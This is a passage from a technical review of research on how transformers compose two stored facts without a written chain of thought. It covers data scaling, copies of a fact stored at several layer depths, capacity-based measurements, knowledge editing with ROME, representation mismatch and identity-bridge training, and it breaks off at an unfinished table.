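They traced most of this growth to the number of possible relation sequences. With 20 relations, there are 400 sequences of two and 160,000 sequences of four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the network needed no more training questions than for two hops. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports that in an idealised two-hop task, the data needed to cover every in-distribution combination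 grows as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and c is between 2 and 2.5. Doubling the number of symbols would then require about four to six times as much data.

The order of training also matters. When the network learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing the questions together from the start did not produce this reduction. Yao and colleagues found that the network learned the first lookup in its lower layers during the early stages, then added further lookups above it in later stages.

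Depth was a separate limit on accuracy. On the smaller dataset, a two-layer network scored 31% on two-hop questions and a three-layer network scored 96%. A network needed five layers to reach 95% on four-hop questions. A network therefore needs both enough examples and enough layers, and a shortage of either could look like an inability to combine facts.

### Do these results apply to large pretrained models?

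The small models learned under unusual conditions. In the main run by Wang and colleagues, a network trained for 700,000 steps, 50 times the initial 14,000, saw each example more than 1,000 times. The data also contained more than seven two-hop examples for every in-distribution fact, and the symbols meant nothing outside the dataset. Ye and colleagues argue that composed facts are also common in real text, but they describe their findings as preliminary guidance about large models.

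Some results from larger models fit the pattern. When Llama 3 8B had to name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, only the first fact, which language she prefers, was new. The second, who created that language, may well have appeared in compositions during pretraining, so the question resembles the small models' OI questions. Llama sometimes answered questions of this kind correctly. For Russ, neither fact had been used in a composition, and the model failed completely, as it would on an OO question.

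Results for new second-hop facts fit this requirement less well. Feng and colleagues taught a model about a new mayor of Tokyo, and it could use that fact as a second hop to some extent. Shi's fine-tuned models did well on questions that ended in an altered fact, though overtraining may explain part of their score. Neither training procedure used the new fact in a composition, so if second-hop exposure were strictly required, both should have failed.

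A model's exposure to an entity during pretraining may carry over to new facts about that entity. For example, Tokyo must have served as a bridge entity in many sentences before the model learned about its new mayor. This kind of exposure was not enough for the small networks of Ye and colleagues, which failed on facts that had never appeared as second hops, even when the entity had served as a bridge with other relations. If pretrained models differ, each new fact needs less training in composition than the small-network results suggest.

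A second possibility is that the network learns in pretraining to treat an entity it has just retrieved as if the entity's name had been in the input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) imitates this by adding training examples in which the correct output is the entity in the input. Small models could then compose held-out facts, although often through a shortcut. The paper suggests that large models acquire something similar in pretraining. But in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a GPT-2-like model with 20 relation types and no two-hop examples still scored zero after this training.

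Karmim and colleagues expect larger models to have the same problem, because the compositionality gap persists in models with up to 175 billion parameters and greater size cannot make up for a missing training signal. But a gap can persist even when a model answers many questions correctly, as Gemini 3 Pro does. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts in long natural documents could replace explicit compositions.

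The four-fact example would make a cleaner test in a large pretrained model. Researchers could teach the model facts about Russ and Hay in separate documents, train it on two-hop examples that combine each fact with other facts but not with each other, and then ask for the birth city of Russ's spouse. For a control group of people, the model would learn the same kinds of single facts but see no two-hop examples. Balesni and colleagues came close to this design, but every two-hop example in their training data was about a triplet that did not appear in the test.

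## Copies of the same fact in several layers

The layer-order explanation depends on each fact being stored at only one depth. Suppose instead that a network stores Hay's birthplace in layer 8 and again in layer 24. If it identifies Hay in layer 15, the copy in layer 8 is too early to use, but the copy in layer 24 can still supply the answer. The layer 8 copy can serve as the first hop when someone asks for the mayor of Hay's birth city.

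Duplicate storage means that the network can retrieve the same fact at more than one depth. The copies can have different weights, as long as each can turn a state representing Hay into one representing Showing. *Hopping Too Late* concludes from back-patching that two-hop questions need the later layers to do the same job as the earlier ones, which suggests a need for duplicate storage.

### How copies change the odds

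Suppose a network holds m copies of the first fact and n copies of the second, all at different depths. The question fails only if every copy of the second fact lies below every copy of the first. There are (m + n)!/(m! n!) ways to divide the depths between the two facts, and only one of them has this arrangement. If all of them are equally likely, the chance that a usable pair exists is

P = 1 − m! n! / (m + n)!

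| Copies of the first fact | Copies of the second fact | Chance of a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 2 | 5/6 (83%) |
| 3 | 3 | 19/20 (95%) |

The top row shows the one-copy prediction that Balesni and colleagues tested. The formula keeps that prediction's other assumptions, such as random depths and very short lookups, and adds the assumption that the model can access any of the copies when answering a question.

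Training is unlikely to scatter copies at random. Two copies of each fact would be enough for every pair if one were in the lower half of the network and the other in the upper half, but extra copies would hardly help if they were all in the same few layers.

Duplicate storage can explain why a model succeeds on some questions, but it makes layer order a weaker explanation for the failure on Russ and Hay. If fine-tuning had stored each fact twice at random depths, latent accuracy should have been about 83%, but it was zero.

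### Counting copies by measuring capacity

A network that stores every fact twice should need almost twice as much room for them. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) used this idea to infer how small transformers answer two-hop questions. They compared three possible algorithms. For the question "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", these are:

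- An answer table, h(Bob, mother, boss), which stores the answer to each two-hop question separately.
- Two functions, f2(f1(Bob, mother), boss), where f1 and f2 hold the same facts but f2 lies in later layers.
- One reused function, f(f(Bob, mother), boss), which stores each fact once and looks up both hops in the same place. A standard transformer can't do this in a single pass.

For each algorithm, they calculated the entropy of the data, which is the number of bits needed to specify everything the network must store. Let N be the number of people and R the number of relations between them. Each relation points to a random person, so one fact takes log2 N bits. The network must also learn which N of the N0 = 4 × 10^11 possible names are in use, which takes about N log2 N0 bits.

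The full dataset also gave each person four properties, such as an employer, that could be final answers but not bridge entities. The table omits these properties and shows the formulas' results for 1,000 people and 17 relations.

| Algorithm | Bits to store | Total | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reused function | N log2 N0 + N R log2 N | 208,000 | 104,000 |
| Two functions | N log2 N0 + 2 N R log2 N | 377,000 | 189,000 |
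| Answer table | N log2 N0 + N R² log2 N | 2.9 million | 1.5 million |

The names take about 38,500 bits in each row. The 17,000 single facts take about 10 bits each, or 169,000 bits in total, and the second algorithm stores them twice. The answer table instead stores the answers to 289,000 two-hop questions.

The last column uses Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that well-trained transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* cites a test in which some linear models stored about 40% more bits per parameter than transformers, so this figure doesn't apply to every kind of network.

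Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Most networks had four layers. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, and a typical run lasted about 10 million steps. To measure how much a network had stored, the researchers subtracted its remaining loss, in bits, from the entropy of the data. For two-hop questions, they first estimated how well the network had learned each hop from its loss on the final answer.

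On single facts alone, the networks stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2. On latent two-hop questions, the smallest networks for each dataset did little better than chance. As networks grew, their information content under the two-function formula rose to almost 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as they came close to learning the whole dataset. The other two formulas fitted much less well. Johnston and colleagues say this supports the two-function algorithm but is not conclusive.

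The measurement rules out the answer table more firmly than it distinguishes one copy of the facts from two. If a network in the 1,000-person example had learned everything and held 2 bits per parameter under the two-function formula, it would hold 1.1 under the formula for one reused function and about 15 under the answer-table formula, which is far more than any transformer is known to store. The 1.6 bits measured for single facts is almost midway between 1.1 and 2, so the choice between one reused function and two functions depends heavily on which capacity figure is right.

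A comparison with chain of thought avoids some of this difficulty. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity, they learned more than they could have stored with two copies of each fact, and the amount they learned approached the level expected for one reused function. Both hops can use the same copy when the bridge entity is written out.

### What the networks could answer

The three algorithms would also succeed on different questions left out of training. Johnston and colleagues removed seven kinds of two-hop question from the training data, one kind at a time, but the single questions still covered every fact. In the simplest test, they removed only individual questions, such as the one about Bob's mother's boss. In each of the other six, they removed every two-hop question with a particular first person, first relation, bridge entity, final attribute, first-hop fact or second-hop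 fact.

| Removed from two-hop training | Answer table | Two functions | One reused function | Result without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete questions only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| Any part of the first or second hop | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Failed |

The results matched the two-function column in all seven tests, though some tests are more informative than others. If "mother" never appears in a two-hop question, a network might fail only because it has never seen the word in that kind of sentence. Removing a single fact avoids this problem because the person and the relation both still appear in other two-hop questions, and the networks failed that test too.

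This failure is more complete than duplicate storage alone would predict. A network that could answer the single question about a removed fact must have stored at least one copy of it. A copy in the lower layers should have worked as a first hop, and a copy in the upper layers as a second hop, but the fact worked in neither position. Evidently, a copy needed more than a suitable depth to be usable.

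Results with chain of thought were more mixed. The networks always handled second-hop facts that had been left out of two-hop training, but never questions whose first person had been left out. The other tests gave different results in different runs. Johnston and colleagues conclude that capacity is an imperfect predictor of what a network can generalise to.

In another experiment, with 4 relations instead of 17, the networks did learn an answer table. The data still contained ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. Because there are as many two-hop questions per fact as there are relations, each two-hop question now appeared 2.5 times (10/4) as often as each single-fact question, up from 0.6 times with 17 relations. The networks filled their capacity with two-hop answers and barely learned the single facts. Composing would eventually have given them a lower loss, but they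 would first have had to lose answers they had already learned.

Johnston and colleagues looked for the first hop directly and found no support for two functions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal states. If a network computes f1 before f2, a probe should be able to find the bridge entity between them. For comparison, they also trained probes to find an arbitrary relation of the first person that wasn't part of the question. The table gives the probes' loss after the second of four layers. Lower is better, and an uninformed guess scores 6.47.

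| Network | Bridge entity | Arbitrary relation |
|---|---|---|
| 890,000 parameters, answer table | 5.26 | 5.56 |
| 890,000 parameters, two functions | 5.65 | 5.69 |
| 13.6 million parameters, two functions | 3.67 | 3.76 |

The bridge entity was hardly easier to read than an irrelevant relation in the networks that seemed to compose, and it stood out more in the one that memorised. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first network had only 4 relations to learn and the others had 17. But the result means the evidence for two copies in these networks is indirect, since nobody has located the copies and the evidence rests on the networks' capacity and their successes and failures.

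### Early and late copies of a fine-tuned fact

Feng and colleagues came closer to locating copies in a large pretrained model, OLMo-7b. They used their invented facts about the residents (first hops) and mayors (second hops) of large cities such as Tokyo and Nairobi. Each set had 20 facts, so an average rank of 0 is perfect and 9.5 is chance.

Freezing layers during fine-tuning shows where training can store a fact. A second version of the test lets training change every layer, then resets some layers to their original weights. This shows where ordinary fine-tuning actually stores a fact, which matters more for the question about Russ.

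| | Residence, single fact | Residence as first hop | Mayor, single fact | Mayor as second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 layers frozen | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 layers frozen | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24 layers reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 layers reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
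| No fine-tuning | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The mayor facts show duplicate storage most clearly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could recall them almost perfectly with only the changes to the first 24 layers, and nearly as well with only the changes to the last 8. Only the late changes helped much with the second hop. The late copies of the residence facts were weaker, since the average rank rose to 5.10 when the model had only those copies.

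Freezing the early layers also improved the second-hop score, from 1.80 to 0.50 (lower is better), by forcing the facts into the upper layers. When fine-tuning can change every layer, it seems to put more of each fact in the lower layers.

If Llama 3 8B stored the facts about Russ and Hay in a similar way, it had an early copy of the marriage and at least a weak late copy of the birthplace. Layer order would then not explain why the model did no better than chance. The comparison is uncertain, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen models showed the same general pattern as OLMo but combined facts less reliably, especially when the new fact was the second hop. The results also depended on the learning rate, as OLMo-7b learned the single facts equally well at 3 × 10^-6 and 1 × 10^-5 but was much worse at combining them at the higher rate.

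#### Where the second lookup comes from

Feng and colleagues also studied how a model acquires the components involved in using a new fact, which they divide into three groups. Upstream components turn the question into a suitable query, informative components hold the new fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into an answer. After the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, downstream components use knowledge from pretraining to get from "Tokyo" to "Japanese".

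They suspected that this machinery forms when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. The model could memorise the consequence, but it could also learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

To test this, they assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and invented two relations. One linked a person to a city, and the other linked the same person to that city's animal. The training text never stated the link between city and animal separately. The model learned both relations for 80 people, then only the city relation for 20 new people. They then tested it on the new people's animals.

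The model did well on the new people when the first 80 people's cities came before their animals in training, or when the two were mixed. When all the animals came first, it did much worse, although it had learned all the training facts. It still did somewhat better than before, which Feng and colleagues attribute to another, unknown mechanism.

In a second test, they tried to move the new machinery from one model to another. They trained a model on the people's cities and saved its weights, W(cities), then trained it on the animals to get W(cities, animals). They also trained a second copy of the original model on the same people with their cities reshuffled, and added the difference between the first two sets of weights:

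W(graft) = W(reshuffled cities) + W(cities, animals) − W(cities)

If the difference contained only memorised person-animal pairs, the new model should give each person's old animal. If it contained a lookup from city to animal, the model should give the animal that fits the new city.

| | Animal of the new city | Animal of the old city |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled cities, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
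| Graft learned after the cities | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Graft learned without the cities | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The graft mostly carried a lookup, since the right animal for the new city had an average rank of 1.13. It also carried some memorised pairs, which explains the score of 3.30 for the old animals. When the model had learned the animals without first learning the cities, the difference contained almost only memorised pairs.

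A late lookup can work for people it wasn't trained on. Composed text can also teach a model a second-hop fact that no sentence states by itself, if the model already knows the first hop.

### Old facts that survive an edit

Studies of knowledge editing provide evidence about facts learned in pretraining. An editor such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the MLP weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. If the model stores a second copy of the fact in a deeper layer, the edit should not change that copy.

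*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

Zhang and colleagues examined the unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At the last token of two-hop questions, information about the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Reducing the bridge entity's presence in the output of single MLPs made the answer less likely in layers 17 to 21. Earlier studies had found that for single questions, the model retrieves the fact in shallower MLPs, at the subject's name. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the model retrieves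 the same fact from shallow layers when the question names its subject and from deeper ones when it doesn't. Their editing method changes the fact at both depths, and they report large gains on two-hop questions.

An old answer can survive an edit even if the model had no second copy of the fact. The model may link Picasso directly to Madrid, where he studied. The edit may also leave the old fact in place at the edited layer. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) suggests that edits may add a new signal without changing what the network has stored. The written word "Spain" could then trigger the new signal, while a prompt that refers to Spain without naming it could still retrieve the old fact at the same layer.

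Edits to late layers help separate the effect of depth from the effect of the written name. In Shi's experiment, facts edited into early layers worked better as first hops than as second hops, but only the first-hop questions contained the subject's name. *CaKE* (2025) reports the same pattern for ROME, but with WISE, which edits later layers, the edited facts did worse as first hops, even though those questions contain the subject's name. The name alone can't explain that, so depth probably matters for edited facts as well.

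### Adding copies on purpose

If missing copies are the problem, adding them should help. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to insert the same altered fact into GPT-J at one to six depths. They tested it as a first hop on 240 questions and as a second hop on 359. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the model still preferred the true answer to the inserted one in a separate test on other subjects with the same relation, which the edit should not affect.

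| Edited layers | Altered fact as first hop | Altered fact as second hop | True answer preferred for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 4% | 76% |
| 10 | 23% | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 14% | 9% | 66% |
| 20 | 3% | 10% | 66% |
| 5, 20 | 28% | 6% | 61% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 28% | 13% | 51% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25% | 16% | 39% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23% | 40% | 17% |

Single edits fit the layer-order explanation, since an early edit works better as a first hop and a late edit works better as a second hop. But editing the fact into both layer 5 and layer 20 did not combine these advantages. Second-hop accuracy was 6%, lower than with the late edit alone.

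He and colleagues think the copies in later layers were too sensitive to wording. ROME ties a new fact to the model's internal state for the subject, and in later layers this state depends more on how the prompt is worded. The similarity between the states for two wordings of the same question fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. With an edit in layer 20 alone, the model answered only about 30% of reworded single-fact questions correctly. On this view, adding more copies raises the chance that one is in a layer late enough for the facts to be used in the right order, but early enough to still work when the wording changes.

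A general bias toward the inserted answer can explain the jump to 40% with six copies. With that many copies, the model also preferred the inserted answer for 83% of the other subjects, for which it was wrong. A model that gives the inserted answer to almost any question of the right kind will often be right when that answer is the correct second hop, whether or not it has identified the bridge entity.

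The first-hop results fit this explanation. In those tests, the inserted entity is the bridge and would be wrong as the final answer, so a bias towards it should lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall slightly, from 28% to 23%, although the useful copy in layer 5 was still there. He and colleagues also tested the model while barring it from giving the inserted entity as its answer. With six copies, the model got 56% of the questions it could answer under this restriction wrong when the restriction was removed, compared with 3% for the unedited model.

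This experiment therefore can't show that extra copies restore composition, but it does show that adding a copy can damage other abilities. The same happened in the eight-layer network of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where teaching facts to the upper layers improved answers to some kinds of question but worsened answers to others. Feng and colleagues recommend editing a fact at every depth, but the copies interfered with other facts, at least when made with ROME.

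### Which facts would earn a second copy

Storing copies also uses some of a model's capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. A fact with 1,000 equally likely answers takes about 10 bits, so second copies of 100 million such facts would use 1 billion bits, or about 6% of the total. If a network at full capacity stored every fact twice, it could hold only about half as many different facts. These figures are rough because they apply an estimate for memorising simple facts to a model trained on ordinary text.

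Questions with more hops could require more copies of each fact. If every fact might be needed at any hop, a network would need up to three copies of each for three-hop questions and up to four for four-hop questions. It would also need enough layers to hold them. Yao and colleagues proved that a network that looks up one hop after another in successive layers must get deeper as the number of hops grows.

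Wang and colleagues' comparison of storage costs also suggests which facts would earn a second copy. Suppose the training text contains k different composed statements that end in the same fact. For example, many statements about the capital of someone's home country depend on Paris being the capital of France. If the fact has V equally likely answers, memorising the statements separately takes k log2 V bits, while a late copy of the fact takes log2 V. The copy therefore saves

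(k − 1) log2 V bits

This assumes that the network already has the first hops. For the capital of France, k may be in the thousands. For Hay's birthplace, k is zero because Hay belongs to a test triplet, so a late copy would have saved nothing. Even when a late copy would save something, training doesn't always find the more economical solution, as happened with the networks that got stuck with an answer table.

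If this is right, composition should work best for facts that people often use without naming the subject, and poorly for most rare facts. In a public discussion of the experiment on Russ and Hay, a member of Johnston's team argued similarly that making a fact composable seemed to take so many resources that it would be surprising if many facts, especially rare ones, could be combined flexibly. They also asked whether a fact from pretraining can be combined with any new fact, or only with one that supplies the first hop.

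Feng and colleagues answer part of that question, because their model combined facts from pretraining with new facts, whether the new fact came first or second. But the pretraining facts were about places like the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, which appear in a great deal of text. The model may store several copies of the Eiffel Tower's location but only one of a village church's.

Factors other than how often a subject appears may also matter. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied a looser kind of inference, in which a model uses known facts to guess new ones by a statistical rule. The model could recall some facts, called "inert", but could not use them in this way. Facts that were linearly readable from the model's internal states before fine-tuning were more likely to be usable, even after the analysis controlled for recall and how often the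 subject appeared. If the same holds for two-hop questions, two equally rare facts could differ in whether a model can combine them with others.

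## The bridge entity as an answer and as a new question

Suppose a network identifies Hay in layer 12 and has a copy of Hay's birthplace in layer 20. That copy is late enough to use, but the network may still fail to answer the question about Russ. It learned the birthplace from sentences that contain the word "Hay", so the lookup in layer 20 may respond only to the internal state that the written word produces. After "Russ's spouse", the network has a different internal state, which training shaped to produce "Hay" as the next word.

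This is representation mismatch. To define it exactly, take two states after the same layer: s_name at the word "Hay" in a text that contains it, and s_answer at the end of "Russ's spouse". Let F be the computation in the layers above, which turns a state and a relation into an answer. There is a mismatch if

F(s_name, birth city) = Showing

F(s_answer, birth city) ≠ Showing

even though s_answer makes the model reply "Hay" when someone asks only for Russ's spouse.

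| | What the network has | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | It identifies Hay in layer 20 and stores the birthplace in layer 10 | The birthplace lookup has already run |
| Missing exposure | It identifies Hay in layer 12, but no training example ever needed the birthplace as a second hop, so the only copy is in layer 8 | The later layers never learned the fact |
| Representation mismatch | It identifies Hay in layer 12 and can retrieve the birthplace in layer 20 when the text names Hay | The lookup in layer 20 does not respond to the state from the first hop |

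If the failure comes from a mismatch, the layers above the one that identifies Hay do store the birthplace, whereas they don't if it comes from wrong order or missing exposure. A test for mismatch should therefore change the form of the state without moving it to a different layer.

Balesni and colleagues propose that their models failed because of a mismatch between internal states. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training rewards a state that produces the word "Hay". When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from the state formed by reading "Hay". Training on either fact doesn't make the two states alike. On this view, a chain of thought and shared documents help because neither relies on using the first hop's internal state as the input to a second lookup.

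The hypothesis does not easily explain why a model could sometimes immediately name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. Perhaps the model had already learned during pretraining to use "Scala" both as an answer and as the subject of a new question, but the experiment does not test this.

### Rewarding the model for forming the bridge entity

The same paper's activation supervision, which rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, had two variants. Both add a term to the ordinary training loss:

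L = L(text) + c · L(bridge)

If h is the state after layer 10 at the last token of the bridge entity's description, the added term is one of these:

L(bridge) = −ln p(Hay | h) (logit lens)

L(bridge) = −cos(h, E(Hay)) (input embedding)

Here p is the probability obtained by applying the logit lens to h, and E(Hay) is the vector that enters the bottom of the network when the input is "Hay". The logit-lens term favors Hay as an answer, while the embedding term favors something closer to Hay as an input, the form that is missing according to the mismatch hypothesis. The best values of c were 0.01 for the logit lens and 0.1 for the embedding.

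Neither variant generalized to new bridge entities. With the embedding term, the cosine similarity on test questions stayed at about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the model seemed to overfit quickly. It had apparently learned what to produce at layer 10 for particular training descriptions. The birthplace lookup for Hay therefore never received a state that resembled the written name, so the mismatch hypothesis remained untested.

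E(Hay) may also be the wrong target. It is what the first layer receives, but by layer 10 the state at a written "Hay" has changed a good deal, and a later lookup may need that changed version. Shi's replacement experiment inserted states of this kind, and accuracy rose. The rise is consistent with a mismatch, but it could also have occurred because the first hop had failed on some of those questions.

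Balesni and colleagues point out another limit of their method. The losses reward the model for forming the bridge entity, but not for using it as the subject of another lookup. They suggest a loss that also rewards the model when the bridge state influences the final answer, for example by maximising the gradient of the answer with respect to that state. This would need second-order gradients, which are hard to compute when training is spread across many machines.

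### Inside an eight-layer network

The small network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* learned to answer II and OI questions but not IO or OO questions, so the researchers could compare its successes with its failures. Like Wang and colleagues, they found the bridge entity at the first relation's position by layer 5, and they treated the state there as the network's internal representation of that entity.

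The researchers then tested whether this state is interchangeable between contexts. Suppose the network is working out the birth city of Russ's spouse, Hay, and Dan's boss is also Hay. The researchers would replace the layer-5 state from "Russ's spouse" with the one from "Dan's boss" and check whether the network still answered "Showing". They also replaced the state at the last position with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the last position could not already hold "Showing". Replacing the bridge state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using that state.

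Early in training, the swap usually failed. States from in-distribution facts began to work first, at about the time accuracy on II questions rose. States from held-out facts began to work later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. A held-out first hop seems to become usable once it produces the same state as other facts that lead to the same entity, which fits the clusters Ye and colleagues described.

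The swap compares one answer state with another, so it can't show whether either resembles the written name. To test that, the researchers compared the bridge entity's state after layer 5 with the state that the entity's name produces after layer 1. The cosine similarity was −0.003, so the two were essentially unrelated, though some of the difference may come from depth alone. Still, this network answered II questions perfectly, so a difference in form is harmless if the upper layers have learned the second fact in the form that the first hop produces.

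According to both the paper and Wang and colleagues, the upper layers had not learned the held-out facts in that form because the lower layers can already answer single-fact questions, so the upper layers only need to pass the answer on to the output.

To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map from the state at the last position after layer l to the state there after the final layer:

h(final) ≈ W h(l)

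They fitted W on some examples and checked it on others. From layer 5, the map was nearly perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions. They conclude that the upper layers act as linear mappers on single facts but must combine information nonlinearly for two-hop questions.

The result for single facts supports the idea that the answer is already present by layer 5. The claim about nonlinear work is weaker. The map takes only the last position as input, and at layer 5 the bridge entity is still at the position before it, so no such map could supply the information that attention has not yet moved. The poor fit therefore shows that the answer is not finished, but gives little evidence about what kind of computation finishes it. The attention-blocking experiment on the same network is better evidence that the second hop happens in layers 6 to 8.

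### Held-out facts in the form of hidden states

If this diagnosis is right, the network should improve once its upper layers learn the held-out facts from the states that the first hop produces. Training layers 6 to 8 on hidden states raised accuracy on IO and OO questions, which supports the diagnosis.

The result supports the view that ordinary training had stored the held-out facts too low, since the intervention gave the upper layers a copy of each one. It also counts against a strict exposure requirement, because the network could use a fact as a second hop without having seen it in a two-hop example. The new copy responded to the state that the first hop produces, so a mismatch in representation could no longer block the second hop.

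The researchers collected each entity's states from two-hop training questions in which it was the bridge. They began only after the network did well on II and OI questions, because an entity's states are not consistent before then. The method therefore still depends indirectly on exposure, since every entity must have served as a bridge with some other fact, which Hay had not done in the fine-tuning data.

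The success alone can't show that form mattered, and one of the paper's variations seems to suggest that it didn't. IO accuracy also rose when the upper four layers learned the facts from ordinary input vectors. These upper-layer copies of the facts were in the written-name form, which the first hop should have been unable to use. The researchers think this training pulled the network's intermediate states towards the input vectors. If so, training can remove a mismatch either by adapting the upper layers to the first hop's result or by making that result more like a written name.

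A cleaner test would freeze the lower layers while the upper ones learn held-out facts from input vectors. IO accuracy should rise if only depth matters and stay near zero if the mismatch is an obstacle.

### The looped version of the network

Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers tried a looped network, whose top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four. The shared weights must process both written names and the results of the first pass, which should push the two towards a common form. The table shows how similar they became.

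| Cosine similarity | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity after layer 4, and its input vector | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Bridge entity after layer 5, and its written name after layer 1 | −0.003 | 0.81 |
| Second relation after layer 4, and its input vector | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Second relation in a two-hop question after layer 5, and in a single-fact question after layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

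Both measures for the bridge entity rose sharply. The relation moved closer to its early processed state, but slightly further from its input vector.

The looped networks also answered most questions with held-out second hops. The researchers tested two designs on the symbolic data and on natural-language facts from Wikidata. For the Wikidata questions, they limited how often any one answer could occur with a given pair of relations, so that a network could not do well by guessing from the relations alone.

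| Looped network | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An appendix gives lower scores for the looped network, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO, so the exact figures are uncertain. A four-layer version reached only about 10% on OO, while deeper versions did better. In earlier work cited by the paper, training with a written chain of thought on the same kind of data raised OO accuracy to nearly 100%.

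### Teaching a network that Hay is Hay

In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu try to bring the two forms together by changing only the training data. For every bridge entity, they add an identity example, in which the input is "Hay" and the correct answer is also "Hay". In their main experiments, they train the network on single facts and these identity examples, with no two-hop questions. The test questions are strictly held out, because their bridge entities have never appeared in a two-hop example.

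The later version of the paper, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, begins with a direct test for mismatch. The researchers gave a GPT-2 model the equivalent of "Russ, spouse", took the state at the relation's position, and inserted it in place of "Hay" in "Hay, birth city". Without identity examples, the model completely failed to produce the held-out answer. This model uses the same vectors for input and output words, but that was not enough to prevent a mismatch.

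With identity examples, GPT-2 and small models in the style of Llama, Qwen and Gemma answered almost all held-out questions correctly when C, the number of first-hop relations for each subject, was 1. Accuracy fell as C rose to 9. When the researchers kept identity examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept, so the network had not learned a general rule that it could apply to the others.

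To explain why the examples help, the researchers analysed a much simpler model. Each input token x gives each possible output y a score W(x, y), and the model adds the scores up. For the question about Russ,

score(Showing) = W(Russ, Showing) + W(spouse, Showing) + W(birth city, Showing)

The two relations contribute the same amount no matter who the question is about, so only W(Russ, Showing) can favour Russ's answer over other people's. No training example sets that score directly.

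Gradient descent in this model prefers a table of scores with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values). The norm tends to be small when rows resemble each other. Four scores are enough to show the idea:

| Input | Score for "Hay" | Score for "Showing" |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 (the marriage) | x (never trained) |
| Hay | 1 (the identity example) | 1 (the birthplace) |

If the trained scores stay at 1, the norm is

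√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

The norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The table with the smallest norm therefore gives Russ the same scores as Hay, including a link to Showing. Without the identity example, the score for "Hay" given Hay is also free. Setting both free scores to zero already gives the minimum norm of 2, so minimizing the norm doesn't require raising x. The full proof also requires each right answer to score higher than every other output. It shows that the model answers held-out questions correctly with identity examples, if there are enough entities, and incorrectly without them.

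The simple model has learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, without identifying Russ's spouse. The later version of the paper calls this link a shortcut. It also explains why accuracy falls as C rises. If Russ has both a spouse and a boss, his row contains links to both birth cities, and the scores for "spouse" and "boss" are the same for everyone, so they can't select the right city. A model that relies on such links should be right about 1/C of the time. Standard GPT-2's accuracy fell in a similar way to the simple model's, which suggests that it was using a similar shortcut.

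Stronger regularisation helped at higher values of C, whether it came from smaller random starting weights or from more weight decay, which penalises large weights. In both cases, the states for "Russ's spouse" moved towards those for "Hay" as they passed through the layers, and accuracy on held-out questions rose as the states aligned. This is closer to real composition, because the whole phrase comes to stand for Hay. However, the evidence is limited to two-dimensional plots of a few examples, and such plots can distort distances.

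Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that also learns where to attend. In their simplified setting, identity examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning. They also trained GPT-2 on data of this kind:

| | Two-hop accuracy | Similarity of subject and bridge entity |
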